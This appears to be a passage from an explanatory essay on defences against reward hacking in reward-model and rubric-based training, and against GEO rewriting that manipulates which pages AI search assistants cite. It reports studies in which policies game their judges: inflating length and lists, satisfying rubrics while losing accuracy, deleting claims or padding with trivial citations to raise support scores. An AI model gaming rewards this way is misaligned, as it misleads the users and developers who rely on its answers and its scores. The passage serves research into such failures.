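A defence for AI search shows how much a few caught examples can help. For *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026), Li, Shao and colleagues collected queries with ten candidate pages each, picked one page per query and rewrote it separately with each of seven GEO methods, keeping its facts the same. They used 36 examples to build a defence with two parts:

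1. They adjusted the model that ranks the candidates so that it would place the original page, and another relevant page, above the rewritten one.
2. They had a language model compare the defence's successes and failures and write notes on using sources, which they added to the assistant's prompt.

Without a defence, five assistants, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, used the rewritten page as a supporting source in 50.3 per cent of answers on average. Both parts of the defence together reduced this to 6.2 per cent. A general warning about manipulated sources reduced it only to 47.0 per cent, and a filter for unnatural text made almost no difference. With the two-part defence, the assistants also used slightly more of the honest pages, and the quality of their answers barely changed. The defence also worked on four GEO methods that were not among the 36 examples.

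The 6.2 per cent result may be too low. The rewritten page had the same facts as the original, so a fair defence would return it to the original's chance of being used, which needn't be close to zero. An honest publisher who tidied a page with the same tools could lose most of the page's visibility. The attackers in this test also never adapted to the finished defence, whereas a GEO vendor can keep rewriting a page until an assistant cites it.

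### Combining many signals

A search engine that combines links, text and clicks is harder to game if spammers have to fake each signal separately. Developers can likewise average the scores of several reward models (an *ensemble*). If the models make different mistakes, a trick that fools one of them raises the average only a little.

Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles of five reward models. They picked the highest-scoring of several summaries, then had a larger reward model compare it with a summary from the original policy. The picked summary won 85.3 per cent of the time with a single reward model, 87.3 per cent with an ensemble whose members shared their early training, and 90 per cent with an ensemble whose members were trained separately from the start.

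The models in an ensemble still shared some mistakes. In a test with a chat assistant, about 8 per cent of the answers in the preference data contained lists, but after training against an ensemble, roughly 50 per cent of the assistant's answers did. Summaries doubled in length. Every model in the ensemble gave higher scores to these changes, so averaging the scores did not prevent them.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a formula for how many independent judges a panel is worth:

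effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1) × ρ)

In the tests, four judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.56 between their errors. At that correlation, even a thousand judges would be equivalent to fewer than 1.8 independent ones.

They also had panels choose among 32 answers to each school mathematics problem. Panels of five judges, using their average score, picked a correct answer for 10 per cent of the problems, although about 37 per cent had one among the 32. Panels of five beat single judges by 2.8 percentage points on average, and their scores exaggerated quality less. The model writing the answers was very weak, so the exact figures may not carry over to better models.

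Disagreement within a panel of judges can't reveal an error they all share. If five judges each add two points for an invented reference, they still agree with one another, and their scores look the same as if the answer were two points better. Afrin and Shihab prove that the two cases can't be told apart from the scores alone, so a developer needs evidence from outside the panel. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), training against several evaluators made the reward smoother, but late in training the reward kept rising while accuracy in mathematics fell.

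### Discounting known tricks

Once Google knew that publishers were repeating keywords, it could stop giving credit for the repetitions. A developer can correct a reward model for length or style by adding a term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(quality gap + w × style gap)))

The fit estimates w, the advantage that a style feature gives to otherwise equal answers. The developer then scores answers by quality alone. If an answer with a list of references beats an otherwise equal answer without one 73 per cent of the time, w is about 1, and the correction subtracts that point from the answer's score.

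This correction works best when the feature has no value of its own. Real references are useful, but the correction removes the credit for real and invented ones alike. The recent reward models that gave lower scores to wordy correct answers had a similar problem. The length penalty that made a policy more confident and less accurate also shows that gaming can shift to another feature.

Another defence is to give more weight to the criteria that currently best separate a policy's answers. Yang and colleagues tried one such published method on their medical questions. The stronger judge scored the resulting model at 27.0 per cent, compared with 28.2 per cent for a model trained the ordinary way. They suggest that the method gave the most weight to the criteria the policy was learning to game.

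### Written standards used as rewards

Google's instructions to raters describe quality in words, and a rubric does the same for answers to one question. A rubric is easier to inspect than a reward model because a doctor can read the criteria and object to them. But the policy's reward depends directly on those criteria, whereas a rater's judgement of a page never changed that page's ranking in Google's results.

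Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated two ways this can fail. The judge may apply a good rubric badly, or the rubric may leave out something important. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three frontier models then checked the results.

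To measure the judge's mistakes, the researchers looked at criteria that the judge had newly marked as met by the policy. On medical questions with the weak judge, the panel unanimously rejected 39 per cent of these early in training and 65 per cent later. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as accepting an answer that met half of a two-part criterion or only mentioned a related topic.

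A better judge didn't solve the second problem. With the rubrics, the panel of three models preferred the medical model trained with the strong judge over the original model on 85.8 per cent of questions. Without the rubrics, the same panel preferred the original on 78.4 per cent. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

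The rubrics help explain this. About 90 per cent of their weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9 per cent was for being correct or leaving something out. Writing "mentions side effects" is much easier than listing every way an answer could mislead. Google's advice to publishers had a similar weakness, since adding an author box is easier than showing that an article is right.

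The judges without rubrics were still language models, and no doctor confirmed that the longer answers were worse. Software had also generated the training rubrics. Physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, a separate medical test. Those rubrics are better balanced, with about 76 per cent of their weight on including things, but the study used them only for testing, so it doesn't show how a policy trained on them would game them.

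### Trusting the source

TrustRank gave credit to pages linked, directly or indirectly, from a few vetted sites. Developers do something similar when they choose training text by Reddit votes or crawl well-connected domains first. An AI assistant can also give more weight to pages from sources with a good record.

Relying on a source's reputation fails when someone else can publish under its name. An assistant that trusts a newspaper may also trust the casino reviews in a section of the site that the newspaper rents out. The experiment with swapped journals and citation counts found that language models already give prestige heavy weight, so instructing them to prefer authoritative sources could make this worse.

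Assistants can instead limit how much any one source matters. Li and colleagues describe RobustRAG, an earlier method in which a model answers from each retrieved passage separately and then combines the answers. In a simple vote among five passages, one planted passage would lose but three would win, and the network of paid articles in China had thousands of accounts. The assistant would have to recognise that the accounts belonged together, the same problem search engines faced in detecting link farms.

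Source weighting does make invented references harder to produce. *ATTRICITE* (2026) describes a small model trained to find the paper that a passage of scientific text cites. The model must choose from papers it finds by searching Semantic Scholar, an index of research papers, so it can't invent one. But the training treats the original author's citation as the right answer, so the model could miss the reward by choosing a better source, or get it by choosing one that doesn't support the passage.

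### Limiting optimisation

Google couldn't tell publishers to improve their rankings only a little. A developer can do this to a policy. In the objective from Wang and colleagues, training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. Khalaf and colleagues give the exact solution, which in the same notation is

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(score/β)

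The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", since the probabilities still have to add up to 1. Suppose the old policy adds a list of references to 10 per cent of its answers, the reward model gives one extra point for the list, and the answers are otherwise equal. The best policy for each value of β would then add lists at these rates:

| β | Answers with a list of references |
|---|---|
| No reward training | 10% |
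| 1 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 45% |
| 0.25 | 86% |
| 0.1 | 99.96% |

A high β limits the damage from the reward model's errors, but the formula has no term for whether the references are real. If careful reasoning also earned one extra point, a high β would hold it back just as much. Eisenstein and colleagues similarly object that the penalty doesn't correct the reward model, and that developers want the policy to move when the change is a real improvement.

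KL divergence is also a poor measure of harm. A policy that starts with references in 10 per cent of its answers can put them in every answer with a divergence of only 2.3 nats (the natural logarithm of 10), whether the references are real or invented. A complete change of writing style might produce a much larger divergence without misleading anyone. If the starting policy already invents references, as many fine-tuned models do, the penalty makes that behaviour harder to train away.

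Early stopping avoids some of these problems, but choosing the stopping point normally takes true scores for a sample of answers.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no outside judge. They let the policy write answers while it could see the rubric, then calculated how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. The gap between the two likelihoods usually shrinks as training teaches the policy what the rubric rewards. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 training steps of the panel's highest score. With the weak judge, a developer following this signal would have stopped training partway through, while the judge's own scores were still rising.

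However, the panel's scores in that comparison came from the same rubrics. With the strong judge, the signal kept improving to the end of training, even though the panel preferred the original model's answers when it judged without the rubrics. The signal can therefore detect a policy that has begun to fool a weak judge, but it can miss one that follows a bad rubric.

### Checking claims against sources

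The predictions favour signals with an outside check, because a policy can't improve them just by changing its tone. Developers can reward a citation only if the source exists and supports the claim. *DR Tulu* (2025), about a model for deep research, describes one way to calculate such a reward:

1. Software checks what share of the cited source labels match sources in the model's store of retrieved text.
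2. A language model splits the answer into claims and decides how well the cited text supports each one. Full support scores 1, partial support 0.5 and no support 0.
3. A claim without a citation scores 1 if it doesn't need one and 0 if it does.
4. The final reward combines these scores with a measure of the citations' precision.

An invented source fails the first check, and a real but irrelevant one should fail the second. Using these checks is a large improvement on counting references, because Search Arena users rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones.

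The policy can still raise its score by saying less. Suppose two of an answer's four claims have full support, one has partial support and one lacks a citation it needs. The average support score is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0)/4, or 0.625. Deleting the last two claims raises it to 1, even if they were the ones the user most needed. The policy could also add obvious statements, such as "the heart pumps blood", and cite a textbook for them. Those citations would be real and support their sentences, but they wouldn't help answer the question.

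Eisenstein and colleagues trained a model to write summaries that agreed with the source article, and the summaries quickly became shorter and contained fewer numbers. Using an ensemble of reward models didn't help, because all its members gave high scores to short, vague summaries. Rubrics that reward completeness instead push the policy towards long answers with more false claims.

A developer can try to balance the two by giving one point for a correct claim and deducting c points for a wrong one. Adding a claim then raises the expected score only if its chance of being correct is above c/(1 + c). With c = 1 the threshold is 50 per cent, and with c = 4 it is 80 per cent. The right threshold for the name of a film is probably too low for the dose of a drug. This scoring also counts every claim equally, so the developer still needs some way to judge which claims matter.

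A model may also write an answer from memory and then search for a source to attach. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) addresses a related problem by changing the evidence during training and measuring whether the model's judgement of that evidence's usefulness also changes. A model that answers without searching gets no citation reward. These tests reduce the reward for citing sources the model didn't use, but a model can still faithfully use a source that is wrong.

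### Rewarding publishers for checkable facts

Xu and colleagues proposed a similar reward for AI search in August 2026. Their system credits facts that a page's earlier version supports, penalises signs of manipulation, and ranks pages by the combined result. They simulated five rounds in which publishers rewrote pages and the search system responded.

Their main measure adds together the percentage by which the defence cuts the rewritten pages' visibility and the percentage change from the original pages' visibility. The new system beat the best of three simpler defences by 12.1 percentage points on average. But the measure is seriously flawed, because a defence that fully reverses the effect of rewriting can score lower than no defence. Suppose rewriting raises a page's visibility from 20 to 30. A defence that restores it to 20 scores 10/30 + 0, or 33 per cent, while doing nothing scores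 0 + 10/20, or 50 per cent.

In the main test on shopping questions, rejecting suspicious pages cut publishers' visibility to about half its original level, while the new system left it 2 per cent above the original level. A language model also rated the factuality of the rewritten pages at 0.82 out of 1, compared with 0.78 to 0.79 under the other defences. Ratings of the final answers improved only slightly, from between 0.51 and 0.52 to 0.52. These results suggest that the reward encourages somewhat better rewriting, but they don't show a large benefit for users.

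The system needed both its reward and its penalty. Without the penalty, publishers collected the reward and kept manipulating. When a publisher was told the exact rule, the system scored lower on the main measure but still well above a simple warning. This is a modest argument against relying on secrecy, since a publisher who knows the rule can still profit from adding checkable facts.

The choice of source mattered more than keeping the rule secret. When the researchers let an attacker create an extra web page supporting its false claims, and the system checked the claims against that page, many passed. The researchers therefore checked each page only against its earlier version. A new page has no earlier version, so it can't earn the reward.

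### What checking costs

Checking is expensive even when a language model does it. The stronger judge in Yang and colleagues' study cost at least 20 times as much as the one that supplied the reward, so they used it only every 20 steps. Looking up sources adds to the cost and causes delays.

A training run might need scores for four million answers, each with ten factual claims. If an automatic check costs a tenth of a cent per claim, checking every answer costs $40,000. If a doctor charges $120 an hour and needs 15 minutes per answer, it costs $120 million. The developer could instead have the doctor check 1,000 answers for $30,000, which is enough to estimate how often a common error occurs. But a trick that appears in one answer out of 10,000, which is often enough for training to reinforce it, has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in that sample.

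Some expert claims are easy to check. Software can check whether a paper exists, and a language model can usually tell whether a guideline gives the stated dose. It takes more work to establish that a study was well designed or that no trial has tested a treatment, because the evidence may be spread over hundreds of papers. A claim based on a surgeon's unpublished experience may have no source to check.

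Judgements about a particular case are harder still. Suppose a frail woman with heart failure asks whether to have an operation. An assistant can correctly cite a trial in which the operation helped, but the trial may have excluded patients as frail as she is. Two good cardiologists who read the same papers might give her different advice. Her recovery would be some evidence of who was right, but only months later, and nobody would know how she would have done with the other choice.
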